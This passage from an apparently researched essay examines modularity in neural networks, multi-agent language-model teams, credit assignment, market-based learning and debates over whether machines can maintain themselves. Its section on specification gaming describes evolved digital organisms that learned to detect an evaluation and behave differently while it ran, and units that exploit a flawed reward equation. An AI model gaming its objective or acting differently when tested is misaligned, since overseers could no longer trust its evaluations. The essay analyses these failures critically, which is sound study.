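| Neurons disrupted | Loss within the area | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
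| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-2, an older and much weaker model that could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. The pattern is therefore less likely to come only from differences in the tasks' vocabulary.

These results qualify the two older studies. Arithmetic problems in different formats used many of the same neurons, so large models seem to reuse parts that Csordás and colleagues' small networks duplicated. The architecture probably makes this reuse easier, because a language model applies the same weights to the tokens at every position in the text. The modules also formed through end-to-end training on one objective. They are far from cleanly separated, however, because even within an area, most of the neurons important for one task were not among the most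 important for another.

Han and colleagues emphasise that nothing in the models' objective penalises active neurons, whereas brains have to save energy. They conclude that an energy cost is not necessary for modules to form. The evolved networks that became modular under a connection cost therefore show one route to modules and not the only one. (Developers do usually add a mild penalty on large weights, which the comparison with brains leaves out.)

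Penalties still make modules more distinct. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) found that pressure to use fewer weights concentrated each task in its own small set of weights, mostly in the later layers, while the early layers stayed shared. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) made groups of neurons compete during training, which produced specialised modules while keeping accuracy close to normal. Forcing the weights into clusters did not by itself give the clusters distinct functions.

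A module may also be impossible to find by looking at neurons one at a time. Suppose one neuron carries p + q and another carries p − q, where p matters only to one task and q only to another. Deleting either neuron damages both tasks. But half their sum is p and half their difference is q, so an experimenter who removes one of these combinations can damage one task and spare the other.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched for such combinations in networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. They scored how cleanly two tasks could be separated. In one type of network, the score was 0.00 when they deleted individual neurons, 0.37 when they allowed rotated combinations like the one above, and 0.47 when they allowed more general combinations. For large vision and language models, they used a weaker test of whether inputs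 with the same meaning or style lay close together in the right combination.

This finding shows a further difference between modules in neural networks and living parts. Two such modules can consist of the same neurons, in which case neither has components of its own to maintain or a boundary to repair. They are separate in the way that two radio stations received through one aerial are separate.

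### One controller for every limb

Some designs come closer to the proposal by building a system from many copies of one small unit, each acting on local information. *One Policy to Control Them All* (2020) applies this to simulated bodies. Each limb has its own copy of the same controller, which reads that limb's state and sets its motor. The copies pass messages in both directions through the body. In a leg, for instance, messages could pass from the foot's copy to the shin's, then to the thigh's and so on, before others travel back down.

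A training program collects experience from several different bodies and uses it to adjust the copies' shared weights end to end. Since no weight belongs to a particular limb, a body with six limbs needs no more parameters than a body with four. The limbs share one network, as the cells of the lizard pattern did.

Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, did the same for the senses. They fed each sensory input into its own copy of a small network, and an attention mechanism combined the copies' messages into one signal for choosing an action. The system kept performing its task even when they shuffled the inputs several times during an episode. An ordinary network would typically fail because it learns a fixed meaning for each input, for example that input 3 is the angle of a pole.

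Shuffling does little harm for two reasons. The attention step adds up the messages, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The units also have no fixed positions, so each has to interpret its signal using only the signal itself, which trains it to handle any input.

*The Generalist Brain Module* (2025), a review of networks built from repeated modules, makes this argument in general terms. Each copy of a module receives input from a different position in the task, so the module trains on more varied data than a specialist would. The review finds that this helps with very new versions of the same task, but it is unclear whether the benefit extends to other tasks. For example, a module that can control any leg may be useful only for legs.

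### The Thousand Brains Project

The Thousand Brains Project applies the idea of repeated units to intelligence in general. It builds on Jeff Hawkins's Thousand Brains Theory of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain. The neocortex consists of many similar columns of cells. According to the theory, each column is a partly independent system that learns its own models of objects by sensing and moving.

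*The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes how to build such a system in software, and presents a first version called Monty. Its basic unit, the learning module, represents one column. A module that receives touch signals from a fingertip could learn a model of a mug by recording the signal at each location as the finger moves. Modules share their results in a common format, so a vision module and a touch module can work together to identify an object. Designers can add modules without changing that format.

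Monty is closer to delegation than a mixture of experts is. Each of its modules learns from its own stream of sensing and movement and can recognise things by itself, whereas a single expert's output means nothing outside the model it belongs to. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) gives the first quantitative demonstration of Monty, on recognising three-dimensional objects. Object recognition is a reasonable first test of a theory about sensing and movement, but it is a small part of intelligence and far from the mathematics and programming that networks trained end to end can already do. Monty's modules also depend on their designers for everything except the models they learn.

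### One language model or a team

Language models now often work as agents, using tools and taking many steps to complete a task. Developers can give a task to one agent or divide it among several. Each agent in a team has its own memory and communicates through messages, so it is a module with a narrow interface. Comparing one agent with a team is therefore an unusually direct test of bounded parts in capable systems.

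Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They tested 260 combinations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All designs had the same tools and instructions, and each team shared roughly as many steps as a single agent got.

In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, a managing agent divided the work and checked the results. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined a manager with some direct discussion. The table shows the single agent's average score and the relative change with each of the first two kinds of team.

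| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Agents with a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | no change |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Teams that debated as equals did best on web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%) but did 42% worse on planning. On average across all tasks and teams, using a team reduced performance by 0.3%.

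The extremes differ because, in Simon's terms, the financial task is nearly decomposable and the crafting task is not. To analyse a company, one agent can read its filings while another follows the news and a third assesses its operations, and none of them needs to know what the others are doing until the end. Making a diorite wall in Minecraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. A team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the crafting job was needed, and the team used much of its allowance on messages.

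Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could already do about 45% of a set of tasks. The losses on planning and software fit this pattern, but the command-line jobs show that a low starting score does not guarantee a gain. Their formula picked the best design for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it, though it accounted for only about 37% of the variation in scores. They also reported that separate agents amplified errors 17-fold, against about 4-fold under a manager, but these figures need caution because they come from an analysis of the agents' transcripts. When the researchers counted failed tasks instead, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

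Some of the smaller differences may also be noise, since the software and command-line tests used only 20 problems for each combination. The study divided a fixed budget among the agents, so a developer who can give every agent a full budget might see more gains. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in the study. If the 45% threshold still holds, better models should make teams less useful on the same tasks and more useful on harder ones.

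The study involved no human users. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested agents that interact with a user during the task and concluded that, in that setting, "the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design."

### Which of the three claims these results test

Nearly all of these studies test bounded parts. Only a few nest those parts, and in those the nesting is designed in. None of the studies test whether parts should maintain themselves.

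| Line of work | Bounded parts | Nesting |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Save computation. Tidier specialisation made parts of the model usable alone but added little accuracy | Two-level layers, to make the choice of expert easier |
| Modules with known rules | Help when they match the task, but training often misses the match | Not tested |
| Modules found in language models | Form without a designer, with blurred edges | Not tested |
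| Shared limb and sensor units | Tolerate changes in the body or the order of inputs | Not tested |
| Thousand Brains Project | Can learn to recognise objects | The theory allows levels of columns |
| Teams of agents | Gain on tasks that divide into separate parts, lose on tasks that do not | A manager above the agents, but no teams of teams |

A two-level mixture of experts is nested, with units inside larger units of the same kind, but a training program made those units, so it provides little evidence about nesting among units that maintain themselves. In almost all these systems, a module's weights are either fixed or controlled by an outside training program. Monty's modules learn for themselves, but they maintain models of objects rather than their own existence.

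In several of the experiments, researchers damaged parts of a network to find out what the parts did or how well the model could work without them. Csordás and colleagues deleted weights, Han and colleagues disrupted neurons, and Wang, Bhagia and Min deleted most of EMO's experts. None of them tested whether the damaged network could restore by itself what it had lost. Tang and Ha shuffled only the signals that their units received and left the units intact.

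## How the parts are kept working for the whole

Unlike a worn gearbox, which only stops working, a part that maintains itself can work against the larger system, because the actions that keep it going may harm that system. A machine built from such parts therefore needs a way to make each part's success depend on the success of the whole. Animals have evolved controls of this kind over hundreds of millions of years, but the controls still sometimes fail, as they do in cancer.

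### Two accounts of cancer

Levin sees cancer as a breakdown in the electrical communication that lets cells work together towards large goals. In his view, a cell that drops out of the body's signalling network goes back to the goals of a single cell, mainly feeding and dividing, and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. In Bennett's description of the same view, cancer is a loss of collective identity in which isolated cells become less specialised and more like embryonic cells.

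The main evidence concerns the voltage that every cell keeps across its membrane. Desoyer, Šupe and colleagues (2026), in *Cancer*, reviewed 26 studies and found that tumour cells consistently have a weaker voltage than healthy ones. In frogs given a cancer-causing gene, the cells that formed tumour-like growths had voltages of roughly −10 to −30 millivolts, compared with −50 to −70 in healthy cells, and the voltage changed before the growths appeared. In some experiments, making the voltage more negative reversibly stopped cells from dividing.

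This evidence does not settle whether the weak voltage or the cancer comes first. In the frogs, the experimenters used a gene to start the process. Healthy cells also lose voltage when they prepare to divide, so a weak voltage may partly be a sign of rapid division. And in one type of brain tumour, signals from neurons made the cancer cells divide faster, so those cells were still largely part of the body's signalling network. Desoyer and colleagues conclude that the voltage is a consequence of cancer-causing signals and, in certain contexts, also a cause of malignant behaviour.

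The rival account of cancer, which is the standard one, is genetic. According to *Tumor initiation and early tumorigenesis*, Theodor Boveri proposed it in 1914 after seeing abnormal chromosomes in tumour cells, and later work suggested that a tumour needs about six or seven mutations. Each mutation that benefits a cell lets its descendants outgrow their neighbours. On this account, cancer is evolution inside the body, and it can begin without the cells first losing contact with anything.

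Huang, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *The end of the genetic paradigm of cancer*, argue that the genetic account fits the data badly. Some cancers, such as ependymoma, show few or no consistent mutations, while plenty of healthy tissue carries mutations that supposedly drive cancer. The review *From chronic airway injury to lung cancer* reports that 18–32% of normal cells in sun-exposed eyelid skin carried such a mutation. Huang and colleagues prefer to explain cancer through changes in cell state and tissue organisation. *A computational model of organism development and carcinogenesis* builds on the best-known tissue theory, devised by Soto and Sonnenschein, and treats mutations as a result of failed organisation rather than its cause.

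The genetic account of cancer can explain the mutations in healthy tissue. If a tumour needs several mutations in one cell, many healthy cells should have one or two. Cancers without consistent mutations are harder for it to explain. Huang and colleagues accept that ordinary natural selection probably explains how some tumours become resistant to drugs.

If Levin is right, an engineer should protect communication between the parts. If the genetic account is right, the engineer should instead guard against parts that copy themselves with variations and compete for resources, because selection will favour whichever parts copy themselves best. The modules of an ordinary neural network do not reproduce, so this second danger does not arise for them.

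### Bennett's formal analogue

Bennett offers a version of the problem that applies to any system made of parts. Each part has a set of policies that are correct for its own task, and the collective has a policy only if some policy is in every part's set:

Π(whole) = Π(part 1) ∩ Π(part 2) ∩ …

Suppose two pumps on one pipe have to run at the same speed. Pump A works at speeds 1 to 4 and pump B at speeds 3 to 6, so together they can run at 3 or 4. Then a manager limits pump A to speeds 1 and 2 to save power. Each pump can still run, but they no longer have a speed in common. Bennett calls such a system over-constrained, and any group of parts that still has a policy in common is a splinter. Here, each pump is a splinter on its own. In a system with more parts, several might keep working together without the rest.

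The proof takes one line, because a policy that suited every part would by definition be in the overlap. Bennett calls the result cancer-like "purely by analogy" and concludes from it, as from the Law of the Stack, that the lower levels should be constrained no more than necessary.

The model captures one way for a collective to fail, but probably not the one that matters most in cancer. It doesn't represent a part that gains by defecting. Even if the pumps shared a workable speed, one of them could still do better by departing from it, as a fast-dividing cell does on the genetic account. Real bodies also depend on strong constraints. The gene *RB1* normally restrains cell division, and cells that lose it are more likely to become cancerous, so in that case loosening control causes the defection. Bennett accepts that constraints can be too loose to hold a collective together, but the formalism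 gives a designer no way to tell whether a part with workable options will take one that serves the whole.

### What each part contributed

Engineers have mostly approached this by having each part learn from a reward, and trying to choose the rewards so that a part does well only by helping the whole. The difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out how much each part contributed when the team produces only one result.

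The simplest scheme gives every part the team's result as its reward. This removes any conflict, but each part then receives a signal that mostly reflects what the others did. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who were working at NASA, studied a better signal that researchers now call the difference reward:

Dᵢ = G(everyone) − G(everyone except i)

Here G is the result of the whole. Wolpert and Tumer first called it the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

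Suppose three robots photograph three sites worth 10, 6 and 4 points. Each site scores only once, however many robots visit it. Robots A and B start at the first site and C at the second.

| What happens | Team result, which is also A's shared reward | Result without A | A's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| A moves to the third site | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| A moves to the third site, and C wanders off | 14 | 10 | 4 |

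In the last row, A has made a good move, but its shared reward has dropped from 16 to 14 because of C's mistake, so a robot learning from the shared reward would learn to avoid that move. A's difference reward rises from 0 to 4 whatever C does. With a hundred robots, the actions of the others would almost completely obscure each robot's contribution to the shared reward.

The difference reward also keeps the parts aligned with the whole. The second term, the team's result G without robot A, doesn't depend on what A does, so any action that raises A's reward by 4 also raises G by 4.

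Calculating this reward requires knowing what would have happened without each part, which usually means running the simulation once more for every part. The reward also doesn't solve problems that need two parts to act at once. If it takes two robots to lift a crate worth 10, each earns 10 when both are there, but the first to arrive earns nothing while it waits. Jakob Foerster and colleagues reduced the need for extra simulations in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2018), which trains units in the computer game StarCraft. A central network estimates how the team would have done if one unit had acted differently. This worked better than the methods they compared it with, but it brings back a single network that observes the whole system during training.

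### Modules that pay each other

A market divides the same calculation among the parts. In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), the computer scientist Eric Baum described the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. It consists of many small programs, each with some money, that bid at every step for the right to act. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, changes the state of the problem, and collects the next winner's payment. The program that finishes the problem receives a reward from outside.

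Suppose program A wins the first auction with a bid of 20. It makes the problem easier to solve, and program B then pays it 60 for control. B solves the problem and earns 100, so each program makes a profit of 40. If A had left the problem hard to solve, no program would have paid much to take over, and A would have lost money. Programs that run out of money disappear, while rich ones produce altered copies of themselves.

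Baum thought earlier systems of this kind had failed because programs could gain money without helping, so he imposed two rules. Programs can pass money to each other but cannot create or destroy it, and the program that controls the problem owns that control and can sell it. Under these rules, a program can profit in the long run only by increasing the final reward or by moving the problem closer to it.

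Baum and Igor Durdanovic tested their economy on Blocks World, in which a program moves coloured blocks between piles to match a target pile. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000) reports that the economy, which started from random code, solved almost all problems with targets 200 blocks high, while competing learning methods managed at most 8 blocks. The economy also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

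However, a program can profit by bidding less than control is worth to it, for example by bidding 50 when the value is 60 and keeping the difference. Prices then stop reflecting how useful each state of the problem is, so earlier programs learn from the wrong signal. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

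No bid ever does better than the honest one. Suppose again that control is worth 60, and the best rival bid is 45. An honest bid of 60 wins at a price of 45 and gains 15. A bid of 50 gains the same, while a bid of 40 loses and gains nothing. If the rival bids 70 instead, the only way to win is to pay 70, which is more than control is worth.

But now the seller gets 45 for something worth 60, so the price is still too low. Chang and colleagues therefore gave every module a copy of itself. The copy also bids 60, so the second-highest bid is 60 and the full value passes back to the module that created it. They proved that the best solution for the whole is then an equilibrium, meaning that no module can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The proof doesn't guarantee that learning modules will reach this equilibrium.

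The tests used small problems, including a two-room maze where the modules were ready-made routines, and a task in which modules chose a sequence of changes to a distorted handwritten digit until a fixed network could recognise it. The market found good solutions and showed signs of adapting to a changed task more quickly than a single network did. Large networks were already doing much harder tasks in 2020. Each module also learned its bids by gradient descent on its own earnings, so the market replaced the shared gradient only between modules.

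### Learning rules that stay local

One can also remove the shared signal from inside the network. In backpropagation, the change to a weight depends on information from every later layer. A local learning rule uses only what is available at the connection, perhaps with one signal broadcast to all connections. The best-known example is the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active together.

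Some alternatives to backpropagation do nearly as well on small tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of several alternatives on ImageNet, where a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. With the same network design, backpropagation chose the wrong category for about 71% of the images. The best alternative, which sends errors backwards through fixed random connections, got about 93% wrong. Methods that gave each layer its own target did even worse.

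Later methods narrowed the gap by keeping more of end-to-end training. In *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2019), Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon trained a network one layer at a time. They trained each layer with a small helper network that classified the images, then froze the layer. An 11-layer network trained this way was as accurate as one trained end to end. No error signal crossed the whole network, but the designers still gave every layer the correct labels.

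Deep networks remained hard to train with purely local learning rules. In 2025, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley reported in *μPC* that they could reliably train networks of more than 100 layers by predictive coding, in which each layer adjusts itself to reduce the errors in its predictions of a neighbouring layer. This was an advance, but the tasks were simple image classification. In 2026 developers still train the leading language models by backpropagation. Local rules have mostly caught up with backpropagation on small problems, but there is little evidence that they have done so on large ones.

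### RECLAIM

Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, proposes dropping the shared objective. Zare argues that faults such as flattery and invented facts come from training networks on stand-ins for what people want. The alternative, RECLAIM, is a simulated world in which small networks compete for computational energy. It has no results yet. Zare presents it as a theoretical framework and leaves the experimental protocol to a companion paper.

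Each unit starts with between 5 and 50 nodes and lives on a grid through which streams of data flow, including number sequences, text, waves and random noise. Its energy changes at every step:

E(next) = E(now) + αCV − βK − γ

V is the amount of data the unit processes, K is the cost of its computation, and γ is a fixed charge for existing. The constants α and β are set by the researcher. C measures how well the unit compresses the data:

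C = (size of the input ÷ number of active nodes) × e^(−error)

The error is the difference between the unit's prediction of the next piece of data and the actual data. A unit disappears if its energy reaches zero, and if it has enough energy, it divides and splits that energy with a mutated copy. During its life, a unit also strengthens the connections between nodes that were active together when it had an energy surplus. This rule is local, but the surplus signal is the same for every connection in the unit, much like the robots' shared reward.

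Units can also feed on one another's outputs. Zare expects this to produce food chains, in which some units compress raw data and others find patterns in the results, and an arms race that keeps increasing complexity. Sakana AI had a similar aim for its competing automata, but they learned by gradient descent.

### Whether such a system can be gamed

DeepMind (2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Zare claims that RECLAIM makes gaming of human intent "structurally impossible" because its energy equation doesn't refer to what people want, which leaves no gap between the measure and the intention. Zare accepts that the equation selects units as a fitness function would, but compares it to gravity, which acts on objects without grading them.

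This is true only if the designer has no goal, but the whole purpose of RECLAIM is to grow intelligence. Zare calls the ratio of inputs to nodes a "proxy" for compression and describes several ways units might exploit it, such as shrinking to almost nothing or memorising short repeating patterns. The framework includes a rule or condition against each. Zare also concedes that units might merely survive and never become complex.

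The equation can be checked against one of these cases. Suppose random bits arrive 20 at a time, and a unit with a single active node always predicts "one half". Its error, if averaged over the bits in the usual way, is about 0.69, and e^(−0.69) is 0.5, so C = 20 × 0.5 = 10. A unit that uses ten nodes to predict an orderly stream perfectly gets C = 2. The unit that receives noise therefore gets a C five times higher, although Zare predicts that units will learn to avoid noise.

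To rule out tiny networks, Zare requires the fixed charge to exceed what they can earn. But a charge high enough to starve the lazy unit would also starve any unit that handles the same amount of data with two or more active nodes, however well it predicts. A researcher who noticed this problem could fix it by adding up the errors over the 20 bits instead of averaging them, which would reduce the lazy unit's C almost to zero.

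The count of active nodes creates a second loophole because it leaves out any node whose activity is below a threshold. Dividing a node's activity by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the unit's predictions unchanged. A unit could use this to keep most of its nodes out of the count and multiply its income, unless the program also sets the output of uncounted nodes to zero.

Earlier simulated worlds had the same kind of trouble, even though nobody was grading the creatures for pleasing a person. In Larry Yaeger's PolyWorld, creatures with small neural networks had to find food and mates. *Polyworld Movies*, a page of recordings, describes populations of "indolent cannibals" that stayed in one place, mated, killed one another and ate the dead. Newborns came with a free supply of energy that cost their parents nothing, so children were food. After Yaeger made the parents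 pay for it, the motionless colonies never came back. (Ready mates were probably a bigger attraction than the food, since similar colonies also formed when the dead left nothing to eat.)

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects more cases. Karl Sims evolved virtual swimmers that twitched small body parts very fast. His simulator calculated motion in simple steps, and at high speed the errors built up and gave the swimmers extra energy. Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction by testing each mutant separately and removing the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves while it ran. When Ofria made the test look like the normal environment, they evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test.

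Ofria's case is the most worrying for RECLAIM. A researcher who wants something useful from the ecology will eventually have to choose which units to keep, which means judging them by what people want again. Zare admits that the researcher controls the environment but not the behaviour, and that evolved units might develop internal goals. The narrower claim still holds, because a system that no person ever judges is under no pressure to flatter anyone, but that does not mean the system will do what its builders hoped.

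### Why the shared gradient has been easier

The derivative that gradient descent uses is closely related to the difference reward. The difference reward measures how much the result changes when a part is removed, while the derivative measures the effect of changing a weight very slightly. Finding the difference rewards for a million parts directly takes a million extra runs, but backpropagation finds the derivative for every weight in one backward pass, with only a few times the computation of running the network once.

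Training a neural network to lower a loss also avoids the problem of defection instead of solving it. A weight has no income to protect and no copies to spread, so training can change it in whatever way lowers the loss. In markets and ecologies, the parts do have something to gain, so the designer has to make sure that they can gain it only by being useful.

Training all the parts with a shared gradient has drawbacks. Every step between a weight and the loss has to be differentiable, or the developer needs a substitute for the missing derivative. The computer also has to store the intermediate results, which is why large cellular automata took so much memory to train. After training, a part can't learn from its own experience unless someone restarts the whole process, whereas a new program can join Baum's economy at any time and be tested by whether other programs pay for its work. And since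 all the weights follow one objective, any flaw in that objective affects all of them. The shared gradient prevents parts from improving their own scores by harming the whole network, but the network can still score well on the objective without doing what its developers wanted.

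## Whether a computer system can maintain itself and have goals of its own

The weights of a neural network have nothing to gain or lose, which makes them easy to train together. For the same reason, enactivists think the network has no goals of its own. Enactivism, a school of cognitive science that Varela helped to found, traces the mind back to the activity by which living things maintain themselves.

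A bacterium exists only as long as its own chemistry keeps rebuilding it. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, whatever anybody thinks. A thermostat also works towards a particular state, but a person chose the temperature, and the thermostat would last just as long in a cold room. Enactivists call a system precarious if it would cease to exist without its own activity. In their view a precarious system has something at stake, so things can go well or badly for it, and it has goals that nobody gave it. (The bacterium doesn't have to feel anything for this to be true.)

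If the argument works, self-maintaining parts have an advantage that end-to-end training cannot match. The proposal for AI has so far lacked such an advantage.

### Why autopoiesis is not enough

In 2002 Andreas Weber and Varela argued that autopoiesis by itself gives an organism purposes. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, objected that a system either has autopoietic organisation or has lost it, and that nothing in the definition makes one living state better than another.

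Suppose a cell can hold up to 10 units of energy and stays alive as long as it has more than 0. It is equally autopoietic with 9 units or with 1. The 1974 cell survives many breaks in its wall, but it does nothing differently when a break is likely.

Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity. An adaptive system can tell whether it is moving towards or away from the limits of what it can survive, and it changes its own state or its relation to its surroundings before it reaches them. For example, an adaptive cell that has 4 units and is losing one a minute behaves differently from one that has 4 units and is gaining one a minute. Adaptivity allows things to be better or worse for a system while it is still alive.

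Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the metabolism it regulates. Swimming bacteria have one. Their receptors detect certain sugars without digesting them, and signalling proteins compare the current concentration with that of a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium tends to swim for longer before changing direction.

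In *Strange (mental) machines*, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands ask how a simple organism could evaluate its own state. If the evaluation is a change in the organism's structure, and such changes get their meaning from being evaluated, then each evaluation needs another, without end. If a blind mechanism can do the evaluating, it is unclear why anyone should speak of meaning or a mind. They also describe theorists who keep to the original idea of autopoiesis and think the goals of simple organisms are an illusion, like the Sun's apparent movement around the Earth.

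The bacterium's proteins suggest that a blind mechanism is enough, at least to produce the behaviour. Engineers can easily build a device that compares two measurements and acts on the difference, so machines can be adaptive in this sense. Whether a machine can have something at stake is still disputed.

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no question with four conditions. A system has autonomy if it regenerates the internal constraints it depends on, and it is goal-directed if it tends to keep itself viable. It has agency if it also anticipates possible futures and changes how it interacts with its environment accordingly. It is open-ended if it can rebuild the variables and norms that define its viability. The paper proposes measurable signs, such as whether a system corrects its skills when its viability suffers, so that experiments could provide evidence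 against a claim of agency.

### Jaeger's case against algorithms

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that no algorithm can be an agent in the biological sense. The main argument has four steps:

1. General intelligence includes setting one's own goals, as well as reasoning, learning and solving problems.
2. Only a system that makes itself can set its own goals, because its primary goal is to go on existing.
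3. An algorithm's instructions, objectives and computing environment come from people.
4. Therefore an algorithm has no goals of its own and cannot have general intelligence.

Jaeger describes two more differences between organisms and computers. First, a cell's DNA specifies the enzymes that read DNA, and those enzymes work only after they fold in a fluid that the whole cell regulates. The cell's "software" therefore makes the "hardware" that runs it, whereas computer designers keep the two as separate as they can. Second, organisms live in a "large world", where most problems are ill-defined, while algorithms work in a small world of well-defined data.

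The first step makes the conclusion partly a matter of definition. Jaeger accepts that algorithms can outdo people at specific tasks, and someone who means only this by intelligence can accept the whole argument. The claim about small worlds is much less convincing now that language models routinely explain puns. Jaeger wrote that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguity and that a purely syntactic system contains no double meanings.

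The second and third steps are stronger, but they confuse who made a system with how it works now. Nobody has yet built a fully autonomous cell from scratch, as López-Díaz and Gershenson note. If chemists did build an exact copy of a bacterium, people would have supplied everything about it, yet sugar would be as good for it as for any other bacterium. How a system works now must therefore matter more than its origin. Today's algorithms also fail when judged by how they work now, because almost nothing they compute helps keep them in existence, but engineers might change that.

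Jaeger needs another argument to show that computer systems could never maintain themselves or have goals of their own. He agrees that programs can imitate self-production, for example in cellular automata or in systems of rules that rewrite themselves. But he relies on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's claim that every such simulation must leave something out.

### Rosen's closure argument

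In the 1950s Rosen began with a regress. An enzyme, f, turns a raw material, A, into a product, B. The enzyme wears out, so something else, Φ, has to make more of it. Φ also wears out and needs a maker, β, which needs a maker in turn. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) sets out Rosen's solution as three equations:

B = f(A),  f = Φ(B),  Φ = β(f)

Rosen stopped the regress by taking β to be B, so that the product of the first reaction also makes Φ. He called the result closure to efficient causation. An efficient cause is whatever brings about a change, as an enzyme does in a reaction. The system can take in raw materials from outside, but it makes all of its own efficient causes.

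Rosen held that a material system is an organism if and only if it is closed in this way. He argued that tracing what makes each part of a machine always leads to something outside the machine. Stepney explains that Rosen also counted a running program as a machine, which would make life in software impossible.

Rosen and his followers went further and claimed that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot compute such a system. According to *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra*, they think these systems differ in kind from ordinary complicated networks, while most biologists who simulate cells think they differ only in degree. *Towards Autopoietic Computing* (2010) reports the next claim, that autopoietic systems belong to Rosen's class and so are not computable either. It attributes earlier computer models' failure to achieve closure to this limit. But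 von Kamp's later cells make their own catalysts, so the 1974 cell needed an external catalyst because of how that model was designed.

A computer can handle the equations themselves. All three hold if A, B, f, Φ and β are each the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. This solution is trivial because nothing gets made, but it shows that the circular form alone doesn't prevent computation. Mossio and colleagues found a less trivial solution in the lambda calculus, a formal language in which any expression can be both a function and the input to a function.

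Chemistry offers better examples. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) notes that Rosen never worked through one, and that a network whose reactions produce all their own catalysts seems to solve the regress easily. *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* describes such a network, which uses three raw materials, S, T and U:

| Reaction | Catalyst |
|---|---|
| S + T → ST | STU |
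| ST + U → STU | SU |
| S + U → SU | STU |

STU has two functions, as B does in Rosen's equations. In computer simulations, the network replaced its catalysts as fast as they decayed, and it recovered after losing one of them completely. It died out only if it started with too little catalyst.

Other critics attacked the general argument. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) concludes that Rosen's models are a particular type of mechanistic model, not an alternative to mechanistic models. *Integral Biomathics* reports that some critics found Rosen's central proof wrong because the machines he ruled out do not match a realistic account of artificial life.

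Rubin and colleagues defend Rosen, arguing that some refutations replace his definitions with looser ones, and that one computable model of closure works only because it lets a computation run forever. They argue that if every computation has to finish, something would have to check that all the loops close. That check runs into the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

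This defence is not convincing. The halting problem rules out a checker that can tell whether any given program will stop, but people can often tell whether a particular program will, and simulating a closed network does not require a universal checker. It is also unclear why the computation must finish. A cell has no final answer to reach, and a simulation of one can calculate each step correctly and keep running, as an operating system does.

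Elsewhere in the article, Rubin and colleagues use "non-computable" in a weaker sense, meaning only that no algorithm fully captures closure. They accept that computers can simulate aspects of life. This position is close to the philosopher John Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) repeats the remark in arguing that computation alone cannot produce consciousness.

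Searle's remark applies well to the 1974 cell. Its links maintain a simulated wall but not the computer that runs them, so the program simulates self-production without carrying it out. The remark doesn't apply to a machine that replaces its own physical parts.

### A robot that orders its own spare parts

Maturana and Varela defined a machine's organisation by relations alone. From this, Bianchini (2023), in *Autopoiesis of the artificial*, infers that people could build an autopoietic machine from artificial materials. Bianchini finds that most current AI systems lack the basic features of autopoiesis, but sees no reason in principle why AI systems must always lack them.

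In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes what a self-maintaining, or autopoietic, machine might look like. He was responding to the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who doubts that AI can be conscious partly because it isn't autopoietic. Schwitzgebel doubts that consciousness requires autopoiesis, but argues that a machine could be autopoietic anyway.

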